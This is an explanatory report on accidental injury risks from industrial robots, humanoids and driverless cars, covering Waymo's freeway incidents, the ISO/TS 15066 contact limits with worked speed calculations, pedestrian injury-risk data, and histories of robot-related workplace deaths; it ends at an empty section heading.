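# Near-term safety risks from robots and self-driving cars

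## What counts as a near-term safety risk from a robot or a self-driving car?

A near-term safety risk from a robot or a self-driving car is the chance that a machine already at work among people will injure someone by accident. In January 1979, the arm of a one-ton parts-retrieval robot at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, struck and killed Robert Williams, a worker who had climbed into the storage racks to fetch castings himself. In January 2026, a driverless taxi run by Alphabet's Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, according to Asianet Newsable's *Alphabet’s Waymo Nearly Triples Valuation In 2 Years With $16B Raise*.

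In both machines, sensors send data to a computer, the computer selects a movement, and motors push a heavy body through space that people also use. Their engineering otherwise has little in common. The older machine ran a fixed routine among storage racks. The car carries radar, dozens of cameras and lidar, which measures distance with lasers and detects objects more than 300 metres away, as Infobae described in *Waymo cerró un préstamo de USD 5.000 millones para expandir su servicio* (2026).

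This report covers accidents, not weapons, sabotage or the jobs that robots may take. Arming a drone or breaking into a robot's controls to hurt somebody is a different kind of problem, because an attacker searches for the weak point and keeps trying. "Near-term" refers to machines that companies already sell or operate, including some, such as humanoid robots, that have only just left the laboratory.

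Some researchers have a different worry, that people could lose control of a superhuman AI system and be unable to correct or stop it. The harm could spread very widely and leave no chance to try again. When a robot crushes a hand, the cause is usually inadequate perception or judgment. The injury is confined to one place, somebody can cut the power, and the manufacturer can change the design afterwards. Researchers disagree about how much the two problems have in common.

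### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers distinguish between hazards and risks. ISO 12100, the international standard for the safety of machinery, defines harm as physical injury or damage to health. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. A heavy robot arm that swings at speed is a hazard even when nobody is near it. A fence around the arm doesn't remove the hazard, but it lowers the risk because the arm is much less likely to hit someone.

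Risk depends on the severity of a crash as well as its probability, so a car that crashed just as often per mile on the freeway as in town would carry a higher risk on the freeway. Before Waymo opened its freeway service in 2025, Pierre Kreitmann, one of its engineering directors, said that higher speeds mean "collisions are higher severity", Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*.

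ISO 12100 also divides the probability of harm into three factors: how often and how long people are exposed to the hazard, how likely the dangerous event is, and whether a person could still avoid or limit the harm once the event has begun. The last factor is easy to forget, and harm from robots is often hard to avoid or limit in time.

On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars drove into an active construction zone on US Route 101 in California. The company said that there were no collisions or injuries. Six days later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) still barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the department called their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". In engineers' terms, the department was judging risk, even though the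 incident had caused no harm. It also had evidence from earlier incidents, since Waymo's June recall report had described more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). Repeated incursions suggest that another is likely, and a dozen without an injury are poor evidence that the next will be harmless.

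### Where accidents start

Some accidents start with a hardware or software fault, such as a failed brake, a dead sensor, or a programming error that freezes the controller. Functional safety is protection against harm from these faults. Engineers have long experience with it, and they add safeguards such as a second sensor or a circuit that cuts the power when two readings disagree.

Other accidents happen even though every component works as designed. They are caused by a performance insufficiency, which is a limit of sensing, prediction or decision that leads to harm. On 6 November 2026, the day after the construction-zone incident, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which officers deliberately hold back the traffic behind them. Potter's account mentions no failed sensor or brake. *Waymo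 suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (WFTV, 2026) quotes Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, who said that an automated vehicle can identify everything on the road, but many times it "can't understand context". Riggs is an outsider, and the cause in the software may turn out to be more mundane, but his description fits this type of accident well. A car can detect every patrol vehicle correctly and still fail to recognise that it must stay behind them.

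The remaining source of risk is people misusing or misunderstanding the machine. For example, a driver might read messages because the car seems to be steering well enough, or a worker might reach past a paused robot, assuming it has stopped for good.

One accident can have more than one of these causes. Baron describes a lawsuit by a woman who was severely injured in a bicycle crash with a Waymo car in San Francisco. She alleges that the car pulled over in a no-stopping zone next to a bike lane and that a passenger then opened a door into her path, despite a "Safe Exit" system in the car. If she is right, the passenger made a mistake, and the car had stopped where that mistake was likely to hurt someone. Separating the causes is still useful because they have different remedies. Better perception software might help a car that misreads a police manoeuvre, but a spare sensor would not, and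 neither would fix a worn brake.

### The machines

The traditional industrial robot is an arm, bolted to the floor, that welds, lifts or paints. It works in a cell or cage away from people, according to *Robotics in the Workplace* by the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). The fence provides most of the protection, so the danger begins when somebody enters the cell.

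A collaborative arm has no such fence. It works beside a person, perhaps handing over parts, so its designers have to limit its speed and force or make it stop when someone comes close. Mobile warehouse robots carry shelves and boxes across a floor that workers may also use. NIOSH classes mobile robots that move through the workplace as collaborative robots, while the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, counts transport robots as service robots. An injury figure from one organisation and a sales figure from the other may therefore not cover the same machines.

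NIOSH lists similar dangers for workers near all of these machines: a robot can strike a person, catch them between two objects, or crush and trap a body part. It adds newer concerns for robots that work close to people, including unexpected contact and the possibility that the robot distracts a worker from another hazard.

A two-legged humanoid robot is dynamically stable, which means that it needs power and active control to stay upright. Cutting the power is the standard way to make an industrial arm safe, but it makes a standing humanoid fall over, possibly onto someone nearby.

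On the road, the important line runs between driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a human supervises and remains the driver, and an automated driving system, which does the whole driving task within stated conditions and expects no human to watch the road. The usual way to mark the line is a scale of six levels, from 0 to 5, that the engineering association SAE International maintains. At Level 2 a car can steer and control its speed at the same time, for instance by centring itself in the lane while it keeps its distance from the car ahead. The human has a full-time job nonetheless. "You must constantly supervise these support features", SAE (2022) instructs drivers in its public chart of the levels. At Level 4 the system will not require anyone to take over. (Level 3, in between, lets the driver look away but can call on the driver to take the wheel.)

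A Level 4 system has this independence only within its operating domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its engineers designed it. According to Infobae, Waymo's system is Level 4 and drives only in areas the company has already mapped. The California order effectively narrowed that domain by barring the cars from carrying passengers without a driver on the state's freeways, though they may still do so on city streets. Waymo said it would continue testing on freeways outside California with trained specialists behind the wheel. As Newly Possible points out in *Driving Automation Definitions*, the levels describe features rather than whole vehicles, since a feature may be switched off or unavailable on a given road.

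The levels record which driving jobs belong to the human and which to the system, so a Level 4 system is not necessarily a better driver than a Level 2 system. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a standards text that sets out the scale, gives the example of a driver who uses adaptive cruise control and stops monitoring the road. That person is still the driver under the standard, because the role depends on the system's design, not on what the person actually does. The safety problem remains, because a car whose human supervisor has stopped supervising has, for practical purposes, nobody checking its mistakes.

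### How many are in use

Factories worldwide had a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than the year before and more than twice as many as seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). They installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China, and the federation forecasts 655,000 installations for 2026.

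For the other robots, the federation publishes yearly sales but not the total in use. *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (International Federation of Robotics, 2026) reports that suppliers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, including 117,500 for transport and logistics, the category that includes warehouse robots. The true numbers are probably higher, because these figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers and the federation does not scale them up to the whole industry. The same release reports sales of almost 34.2 million consumer robots. Most of those are household machines, and a robot vacuum cleaner is too light and slow to do much damage, which is a good reason not to rank risks by the number of units sold.

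Sales of full-size humanoids, which the federation defines as taller than 140 centimetres, reached about 7,000 in 2025. *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025* (TechCentral.ie, 2026) reports that many of them do no productive work yet. Research institutes and companies bought them to collect data for training AI models, and carmakers run pilots with a few robots, sometimes dozens, at a time. The article also cites an estimate by Bank of America's research arm of 90,000 shipments in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030. Forecasts for a market this young deserve little weight, but even 90,000 shipments would put many more of these machines near people who have never worked with one.

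Driver assistance is by far the most common kind of road automation, and carmakers install it in millions of ordinary new cars. Driverless fleets are tiny by comparison. According to the forecasting service FutureSearch (2026), Waymo's recall filings covered 3,871 vehicles in June 2026 and 4,488 in November. FutureSearch also quotes a Waymo spokesperson's figure of "over half a million trips each week". Baidu's Apollo Go, Tesla and Amazon's Zoox also run driverless services or trials.

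By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and was adding about 50 million a quarter, according to company figures reported in El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). The industry calls these rider-only miles, which is slightly misleading because the car may be empty. Hubbard (2026) analysed data from California's utilities regulator in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* and found that Waymo now drives nearly half its miles without a passenger.

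### What movement adds to a software error

Most software errors have no physical effect until somebody acts on them, and many can be reversed. A bank can reverse a wrong payment, and an office can restore a deleted file. A program that miscalculates a drug dose can kill, but only if a nurse or a pump delivers the dose. A robot's software directly controls its movements, so an error can injure someone immediately. A software update can't undo that injury, and it may not prevent the next one. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 over construction zones, recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July. In November its cars drove into a closed work zone again.

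People also have very little time to step in. At 65 miles per hour, a car covers about 29 metres every second. If a supervisor takes a second and a half to notice a mistake and reach the brake, the car travels more than 40 metres before it begins to slow. A robot arm moving at one metre per second crosses a 30-centimetre gap in three tenths of a second, roughly the time a person needs to start reacting. This is the ISO 12100 factor about avoiding harm once the dangerous event has begun, and it makes a human with a stop button a weaker safeguard than it sounds. A driverless car may have no such human. On Interstate 280, an officer swerved in front of the Waymo to force it to slow down.

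Robots and self-driving cars also endanger people who never agreed to the risk. A factory worker has an employer with legal duties and should have some training, and a robotaxi passenger chose the ride. The child in Santa Monica and the road crews on Route 101 made no such choice, and when the car is empty, everyone it might hit is in their position. Human drivers also impose risks on strangers without asking them, but licences, traffic law and insurance stand in for individual consent. The question for driverless cars is whether a comparable public process has approved them. Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said in 2025 that she believed society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi as long as companies are transparent about safety. Dave Cortese, a state senator from Santa Clara County, objected the same year that the company was expanding with "as little local control as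 possible". In California, two state agencies regulate robotaxis, and cities cannot.

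## How does a powerful machine injure the human body?

A machine injures the body by squashing, bending or cutting tissue further than the tissue can bear. The risk of injury depends mainly on how hard the machine pushes, how small an area it pushes on, how much energy it carries into the contact, and whether the body part can move out of the way. Speed also matters, but its effect depends on whether the body part is trapped. A robot arm can crush a hand against a bench at a speed that would hardly hurt if the arm bumped the same hand in open space.

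### Force, pressure and energy

A screwdriver in a robot's gripper can be dangerous at a force that the bare arm could apply safely, because its tip concentrates the force on a small area. Pressure is force divided by the area it acts on. A push of 10 newtons (N), about the weight of a one-kilogram object, is barely noticeable from a flat palm, but on one square millimetre it produces a pressure of 1,000 newtons per square centimetre (N/cm²). *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) puts the pressure from a needle above 1,000 N/cm² and that from a foam ball below 50 N/cm².

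Kinetic energy is the energy of motion, ½mv² for a mass m at speed v, so doubling the speed quadruples it. In a collision, part of this energy compresses tissue, which fails if it absorbs too much. Zanella and colleagues cite laboratory tests on skull bone in which the energy absorbed up to fracture varied less than the peak force did. Energy is therefore a fairly good guide to serious injury, though a poor guide to pain, because a needle and a foam ball can deliver the same energy with very different results. The rate of delivery also matters, and some researchers predict concussion from the power of a blow to the head, meaning the energy transferred per second.

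### Why a slow arm can crush

In clamping contact, the machine traps a body part against something fixed, such as a table or wall. In free impact, it strikes a brief blow and the body part can recoil.

A robot arm that acts like a 15 kg mass and moves at 0.1 metres per second has 0.075 joules of kinetic energy, about as much as an apple that has fallen 8 centimetres. If it hits a hand that is free to move, it pushes the hand aside and does little else. But if the hand is against a bench and the arm's motors keep pushing with 1,000 N, compressing the hand by one centimetre, they do 10 joules of work on it, more than a hundred times the arm's kinetic energy at contact. Nearly all the damage comes from the motors after contact, so the low speed gives little protection unless the robot detects the contact and stops pushing.

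Stopping a robot may not be enough to prevent injury. The force of an impact rises quickly and then falls, while the force of a pinch builds slowly and stays constant once the robot has stopped, according to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*. A stationary arm can therefore keep squeezing a trapped hand until somebody frees it. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* names clamping and squeezing as the most common injuries from industrial robots.

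### How much contact the standards allow

The main limits on contact come from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots that the International Organization for Standardization published in 2016. It sets a maximum force and pressure for each region of the body. Designers use these limits for force limiting, one of several safeguards.

In 2025 the organisation copied these limits unchanged into Annex M of its revised standard for robot installations, ISO 10218-2, as Zanella and colleagues report. Under the revised standard, designers can verify only a particular application as collaborative, not the robot itself. This change is sensible because the same arm is more dangerous holding a blade than a sponge.

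The limits are based on the load at which people begin to feel pain. Researchers at the University of Mainz measured this in 100 healthy adults by pressing slowly on 29 places on the body. The specification also drew on earlier German recommendations about forces with a low risk of minor injury. Pain is a cautious choice because it usually begins well below the load that damages tissue, and researchers can measure it in volunteers without hurting them much. Injury data come mostly from corpses, crash-test dummies and accident reconstructions, from which engineers can learn little about bruises or sprains.

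Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce the force limits. The limit is 220 N for the thigh, 150 N for the neck, 140 N (about the weight of 14 kilograms) for the chest and the hand, 130 N for the skull and forehead, and 65 N for the face. They observe that smaller and more delicate parts generally have lower limits, but this holds only loosely. The neck's limit is higher than the chest's, which would be strange if these were injury thresholds.

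These values apply to clamping contact. For free impact, which ISO/TS 15066 treats as lasting less than half a second, the limit in most body regions is twice as high because tissue tolerates a short load better than a sustained one. The volunteers in Mainz were only pressed slowly, so the doubling is based on other biomechanical evidence. The specification has no free-impact allowance for the skull, forehead or face, and it requires designers to prevent contact with the head wherever reasonably practicable.

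Some contacts are hard to classify as either clamping or free impact. Suppose a robot traps a hand against a bench, detects the contact and retreats at once. The hand could not recoil, which suggests clamping, but the contact was short, which suggests free impact. *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (2022) points out that the specification's wording supports both readings. Two competent engineers could therefore set force limits that differ by a factor of two.

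Contact within the limits can still hurt. According to *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, the specification bases them on the third quartile of measured pain thresholds, which implies that three in four people feel some pain by the time the load reaches the limit. The study's volunteers began to feel pain at loads below the ISO limits and reached the most pain they could bear at loads above them. Very few of those who reached that maximum had even minor bruises. The limits therefore seem to allow some pain but stay reasonably far below the loads that cause injury, at least for adults like those tested.

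### From a force limit to a speed limit

A robot's controller can set the robot's speed, but it can't set the force of a collision in advance. To calculate the force from the speed, ISO/TS 15066 models the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The masses are the robot's effective mass m_R, which is the portion of its mass that contributes to the impact, and the effective mass m_H of the body region it hits. The spring represents the soft tissue, and its stiffness k is the force needed per unit of compression.

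The robot approaches at speed v and the person stands still. As the tissue compresses, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up, until for an instant both move at the same speed. Conservation of momentum fixes that shared speed at m_R·v/(m_R + m_H). At this instant the compression is greatest, and so is the force. The energy that has gone out of the motion and into the tissue is

E = ½μv², where μ = (1/m_H + 1/m_R)⁻¹

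The quantity μ is called the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than either of the two masses. A spring that pushes back with force F stores an energy of F²/(2k). Setting the two expressions equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within its limit:

F²/(2k) = ½μv², so v = F/√(μk)

For a free impact on the chest, the force limit F is 280 N (twice 140 N), the chest's stiffness k is 25,000 N/m and its effective mass m_H is 40 kg. If the robot's effective mass is 15 kg, the reduced mass μ is 10.9 kg and the speed limit v is about 0.54 metres per second, well under half of walking pace. At that speed, the tissue stores about 1.6 joules.

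For clamping contact, the specification lowers only the force limit. Zanella and colleagues recommend changing the calculation as well. A trapped body part cannot recoil, so it behaves as if its mass were infinite, and μ becomes the robot's mass. With both changes, the speed limit for chest contact falls to 0.23 metres per second.

The table gives speeds for other regions, calculated with the same formula for a robot with an effective mass of 15 kg. The force, stiffness and mass values are the ones Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi reproduce.

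| Body region | Force limit, clamped (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Top speed, clamped (m/s) | Top speed, free (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 150 | 4.4 | 0.09 | no allowance |
| Face | 65 | 75 | 4.4 | 0.06 | no allowance |
| Chest | 140 | 25 | 40 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 10 | 40 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 75 | 0.6 | 0.13 | 1.35 |
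| Thighs and knees | 220 | 50 | 75 | 0.25 | 0.56 |

A robot may strike a free hand at up to 1.35 metres per second, because the hand is light and gives way easily. If the hand is against a bench, the limit is a tenth of that. The limit for the face is 0.06 metres per second, which is too slow for most useful work, so designers have a practical reason as well as a moral one to keep robots away from people's heads.

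The robot's effective mass is the least certain number in the calculation. The specification takes half the mass of the moving parts and adds the load, so an arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 5 kg workpiece counts as 15 kg. The actual effective mass changes with the arm's posture and the direction of the blow. Zanella and colleagues explain that the simple formula often overstates the mass, which reduces productivity, but that in some postures it understates the mass and permits a speed that is too high. The permitted speed also depends on contact area. Where pressure is the limiting factor, doubling the contact area doubles the permitted force and therefore the permitted speed, which is why designers round off edges.

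*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) explains that the specification treats the collision as fully inelastic, meaning that the two bodies don't bounce apart. Real collisions involve some bounce, but this matters less than critics have feared. The force peaks before any rebound begins, so Zanella and colleagues obtain the same speed limit without the assumption.

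### What the contact model leaves out

The derivation includes no force from the motors, so it covers the initial blow but not the sustained push that can follow when a hand is caught against a bench. An arm that keeps to its speed limit can still crush somebody if it doesn't detect the contact, so protection requires both a speed limit and contact detection.

The people in the Mainz study were healthy adults. A child has a smaller body and thinner bones, and a child's head may be level with an adult's chest, so a movement designed for chest contact could strike the face. Frail or elderly people may also be injured by contact that would not injure a healthy adult. These gaps matter much more now that companies want to put robots into homes than they did when the robots worked only in factories.

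The table has no row for the eyes, and no sensible force limit could protect them from a finger-sized gripper. It also doesn't cover sharp edges. ISO/TS 15066 doesn't allow sharp shapes on the surface of a collaborative robot, and *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* counts a shape with an effective contact area of 0.5 cm² as sharp. That rule applies to the robot's surface, so a kitchen knife in its gripper could still cut someone. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* describes how researchers studied cuts and bruises directly. They struck pig skin, which resembles human skin, and worked out which combinations of mass, speed and shape cause injury.

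The calculation also covers the collision only up to the moment of greatest compression. A shove within the limits can still knock someone off balance and onto the corner of a table, and the fall may do far more harm than the shove. A heavy robot is worse because it keeps more of its energy after the first contact and can go on pushing. A humanoid robot may also lose its balance and fall on someone.

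### The allegations against Figure

A lawsuit about humanoid robots has brought these limits into public dispute. Robert Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure AI, an American company that develops general-purpose humanoids. He sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He claims that it fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives.

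According to *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a blog's account of the complaint, Gruendel alleges that the company's F.02 robot produced forces in impact tests that were more than 20 times the human pain threshold and more than enough to fracture an adult's skull. He alleges that a malfunctioning robot narrowly missed an employee when it punched a stainless-steel refrigerator, leaving a gash in the refrigerator a quarter of an inch (about 6 millimetres) deep. He also says that the company dropped the certification of an emergency stop and that the robots had no reliable way to sense people nearby.

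Figure said that it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and called his allegations falsehoods that it would discredit in court, as Thubron reported in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* According to the blog, he had received a raise and a favourable review only weeks before his dismissal. News outlets do not seem to have reported a ruling or a settlement since the filing, so his allegations remain one party's claims.

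The alleged forces are physically plausible. If the pain threshold in the tests was the 130 N limit for the skull, 20 times that is 2,600 N, about the weight of 265 kilograms. But pain begins at forces far below those that cause injury, so a large multiple of a pain limit doesn't by itself show that bone would break. The fracture claim depends on what struck the sensor, how fast it was moving and whether the sensor could recoil. The gash in the refrigerator is even harder to interpret, because its depth depends on the thickness of the steel and the shape of the robot's hand. Test records could resolve much of this uncertainty if the case reaches trial.

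### What happens when a car hits a pedestrian

A car brings far more energy to a collision than any of these robots. The robot arm in the chest example has about 2 joules of kinetic energy, while a 2,000 kg car has about 125,000 joules at 25 mph. At 40 mph the car has about 320,000 joules, more than two and a half times as much for a 60% increase in speed.

The car keeps most of its energy because it barely slows down. For a 75 kg pedestrian, the reduced mass is about 72 kg, and the two-mass model gives roughly 4,500 joules for deforming the body and the front of the car at 25 mph, and 11,600 joules at 40 mph. These figures are crude because bonnets crumple and bodies rotate, but even the lower one is almost 3,000 times the 1.6 joules that the chest limit allows. The collision also accelerates the pedestrian to about 96% of the car's speed, and the pedestrian then hits the road.

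The same arithmetic explains why a heavier car is hardly worse for a pedestrian. Raising the car's mass from 2,000 to 3,000 kg increases the reduced mass by only about 1%. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, says in *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024) that weight plays no major role because even a small car vastly outweighs a person.

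The institute's study *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2024) analysed 202 American crashes in which the front of a vehicle struck someone aged 16 or over. The researchers estimated impact speeds from physical evidence, crash simulations and vehicles' data recorders, then fitted curves relating impact speed to the risk of injury and death. Police records overrepresent severe crashes because people often don't report mild ones, so the researchers weighted the cases to match national figures.

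The risk of death was about 1% at 20 mph, 19% at 35 mph and more than 80% at 50 mph. Interpolating between the published points gives about 3% at 25 mph and 35 to 40% at 40 mph. A car at 40 mph carries about two and a half times the energy of the same car at 25 mph, but is more than ten times as likely to kill. The risk of serious injury rises at much lower speeds, reaching 10% at 15 mph, a common benchmark for a safe impact, and 32% at 25 mph.

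The vehicle's shape also greatly affects the risk of injury. The front edge of the bonnet was 109 cm high on the median pickup truck and 75 cm on the median car. At 27 mph, the pickup had a 62% chance of causing serious injury, compared with 30% for the car. A high front strikes the torso directly and tends to throw the person forward, where the vehicle may run them over. A lower front usually rolls them onto the bonnet. Deaths followed the same pattern, but the difference was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few crashes.

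Other studies give somewhat different curves. Monfort and Mueller found a 10% risk of death at 31 mph, compared with 24 mph in an earlier American study of crashes from the 1990s and about 35 mph in German data. The American estimates converge at higher speeds. Most of Monfort and Mueller's data came from urban areas, so their results may fit country roads less well. The data also exclude children under 16, because the front of a vehicle that hits an adult's hip may hit a child's chest or head. The curve therefore can't be used to estimate the danger to the child the Waymo car struck in Santa Monica.

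All these figures refer to the car's speed at impact, not its speed before braking. Braking from 40 to 25 mph before hitting an adult reduces the risk of death from more than a third to about 3%. On a dry road, firm braking at 7 metres per second squared slows the car by this much in about 14 metres.

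## How often have robots hurt people, and in what circumstances?

Robots rarely kill people at work. The most thorough US count found 41 deaths in 26 years, fewer than two a year. Most happened in factories, where a fixed robot struck somebody who had come within its reach, often to repair it. Nonfatal injuries are much more common, but nobody knows how common, because injury records seldom show whether a robot was involved and researchers have rarely been able to calculate injury rates per robot or per worker.

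### Deaths at work in the United States

The count comes from *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023). Layne, a NIOSH researcher, used the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles from death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and government files. The census is a good source for factory deaths but has no separate code for robots, so Layne searched the short written description of each death for words such as "robot", "cobot", "autonomous" and "driverless", then read the matches to confirm that a robot was involved.

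In 32 of the 41 deaths (78%), the robot hit the victim while moving under its own power. Fixed robots accounted for 34 deaths (83%) and mobile ones for seven. Thirty-two of the deaths were in manufacturing. Ohio and Michigan, where much of the car industry is, had six deaths each.

At least 24 people (58.5%) died during maintenance of the robot. Of the 17 whose specific task was recorded, 12 were clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Workers may be tempted to do such small jobs without shutting everything down. The true share of maintenance deaths could be higher, because Layne could count only those where the description mentioned maintenance. Descriptions mention it in 42% of the deaths up to 2004 and 73% of the later ones, and he suggests that better record-keeping may explain the rise.

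Robots spend far more time producing than under repair, so even the lower figure means that maintenance is much more dangerous per hour than normal operation. That is unsurprising for fenced robots, because maintenance brings people inside the fence.

The number of deaths hardly changed over the period, with between seven and nine in each block of five or six years. Over almost the same years, annual robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. If the American fleet grew even roughly as fast, deaths per robot must have fallen considerably. But Layne doesn't calculate this rate, and with so few deaths in each block, chance could easily hide a rise or fall of a third.

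### Why NIOSH once counted 61 deaths

When NIOSH opened its robotics research centre in 2017, it said its researchers had identified 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. That number came from the same census, according to ISHN's *NIOSH announces new robotics research center* (2017). Layne's count covers two more years but has 20 fewer deaths.

Layne's paper does not mention the earlier figure, so the reason for the gap is uncertain. Stricter screening is the most likely explanation. Layne rejected cases in which the description mentioned a robot only as part of the victim's regular job and something else had caused the death. The earlier search may also have used more terms or a broader definition of a robot. Layne published his search terms and screening rules, so 41 is the better documented number, but it may not be more accurate.

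He believes his own count is too low. A keyword search misses any death whose description doesn't contain one of the chosen words, such as a description that calls the robot only "the machine". He names "manipulator", "effector" and "AMR" (autonomous mobile robot) as terms that might have found more deaths. The census also removes brand names, and before 2011 it left little room for description.

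Keyword searches also find cases that have little to do with robots. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, files accident summaries by keyword. Its *Accident Search Results* lists 20 accidents under "robot" from January 2019 to February 2024, nine of them fatal. Only three of the nine titles mention a robot or a robotic machine, and one reads "Employee Dies Of Natural Causes". Some of the other deaths may well have involved a robot, but confirming that would require the full summaries.

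### The deaths of 1979 and 1984

CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* (March 1985) reported a death in Michigan in the summer of 1984, which its editorial note called the first documented robot-related death in the United States. Layne and other later writers date the first to 1979, when Robert Williams died at the Ford plant in Flat Rock. Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026) adds that Williams was fetching parts by hand because of a problem with the automated inventory system. The robot kept working after it struck him, and no one found him for half an hour.

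The two dates can be reconciled, because NIOSH based its claim on "information available" to it and had no national census of robot deaths to consult. It learned of the 1984 case because a county coroner reported it through a voluntary scheme (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986, *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*). It could easily miss a death that no coroner reported.

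The man who died in 1984 was 34 and had 15 years' experience in die casting, in which a machine forms metal parts in a mould. Three weeks earlier he had finished the robot manufacturer's one-week course. His robot lifted each casting out of the machine, dipped it in a cooling tank and placed it in a press, a cycle of 27 steps that took about a minute. Safety rails with an interlocked gate guarded the robot, but they left openings 81 and 48 centimetres wide. A steel pole 10 centimetres thick near the robot was meant to stop the arm from swinging where it shouldn't.

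At about one o'clock on Saturday 21 July, he went over, through or around the rails while the robot was running. He had an air hose with him, so his colleagues thought he might have wanted to blow scrap metal off the floor. As the robot turned, its back end pinned his chest against the pole. The robot stalled, but it kept pushing because its program had not finished the movement.

The operator of the next machine couldn't see the man and went to look only after hearing the hose hiss for 10 to 15 minutes. Colleagues tried several times to move the robot with its hand-held programming unit but failed. The director of manufacturing then freed the man with a unit from another robot. He died in hospital five days later of brain damage, after his heart and breathing had stopped. X-rays of his bones and organs showed no injury. The robot killed him through clamping contact, by holding him in place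 rather than striking him.

Sanderson and colleagues concluded that the major factor may have been the worker's behaviour. He had been warned in training not to enter while the robot was running, and coworkers who had seen him do it before had also cautioned him. But their evidence points at least as strongly to the layout. The openings were wide enough to walk through, and the fatal pinch point existed only because of the pole, a safety device that neither he nor management had recognised as dangerous. Afterwards the company replaced the rails with a chain-link fence.

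The paper compares his death with four in Japan. All five victims were experienced workers who had gone within a robot's reach to deal with a problem they had noticed. In each case the robot struck the worker from behind and pushed them against other equipment. In one of the Japanese cases, a worker started a welding robot while a colleague was still within its reach. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, though Layne's figures on maintenance fit these cases well.

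### Recent deaths

A very similar accident happened on 21 September 2026 at an Ottogi affiliate's food factory in Goseong, South Korea. 뉴스토마토's *오뚜기SF 공장서 도급업체 노동자 끼임 사고…나흘만에 숨져* (2026) describes the company's regulatory filing. Two men entered the working area of a palletiser, a robot that stacks goods on pallets, to check a fault. One came out and, believing the other had also left, pressed the reset button. The robot crushed the upper body of the man still inside, a contractor's employee in his forties.

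The worker had been tidying the goods on a pallet, according to the company's account in 이 (2026), *고성 오뚜기 관계사 공장서 노동자 끼임 사망 사고…경찰 등 조사*. Surgeons operated on a burst fracture of his lower spine, but he died four days after the accident. The company said he had developed sepsis and acute kidney failure during treatment.

South Korea's labour ministry found that nobody had locked and tagged the robot's controls before the check, a routine precaution against this kind of restart. It also found that the man's regular job was driving a forklift, not maintaining robots (최, 2026, *오뚜기 계열사 끼임사고..안전조치 미흡 정황*). At the end of September, the police and the ministry were still investigating why he was there and who was supervising. If the company's account is right, the robot restarted because someone pressed the restart button, not because it malfunctioned.

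In April 2025 a robot arm pinned Ronald Adams, a 63-year-old mechanic, against a conveyor at the carmaker Stellantis's engine plant in Dundee, Michigan. His widow's lawsuit, which is still before the courts, alleges that the plant lacked adequate guards and that somebody had used a special key to bypass a safety mechanism on the machine he was repairing. Novosti's *ROBOT UBIO RADNIKA*, which relays reporting by the Detroit News, adds that the machine's supplier blames Stellantis's working procedures.

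Mobile robots can kill in much the same way, though no fence separates them from people. In 2015 a driverless forklift at a water-bottling company in Washington State stopped and sounded an alarm when its sensors detected an obstruction. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, by Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, describes what investigators believe happened next. A 45-year-old dock coordinator bent or knelt under the raised forks to pull away a piece of torn plastic, without first pressing the emergency stop. He was outside the area the sensor covered. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift resumed its work as designed, and the forks came down on him.

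### Injuries that people survive

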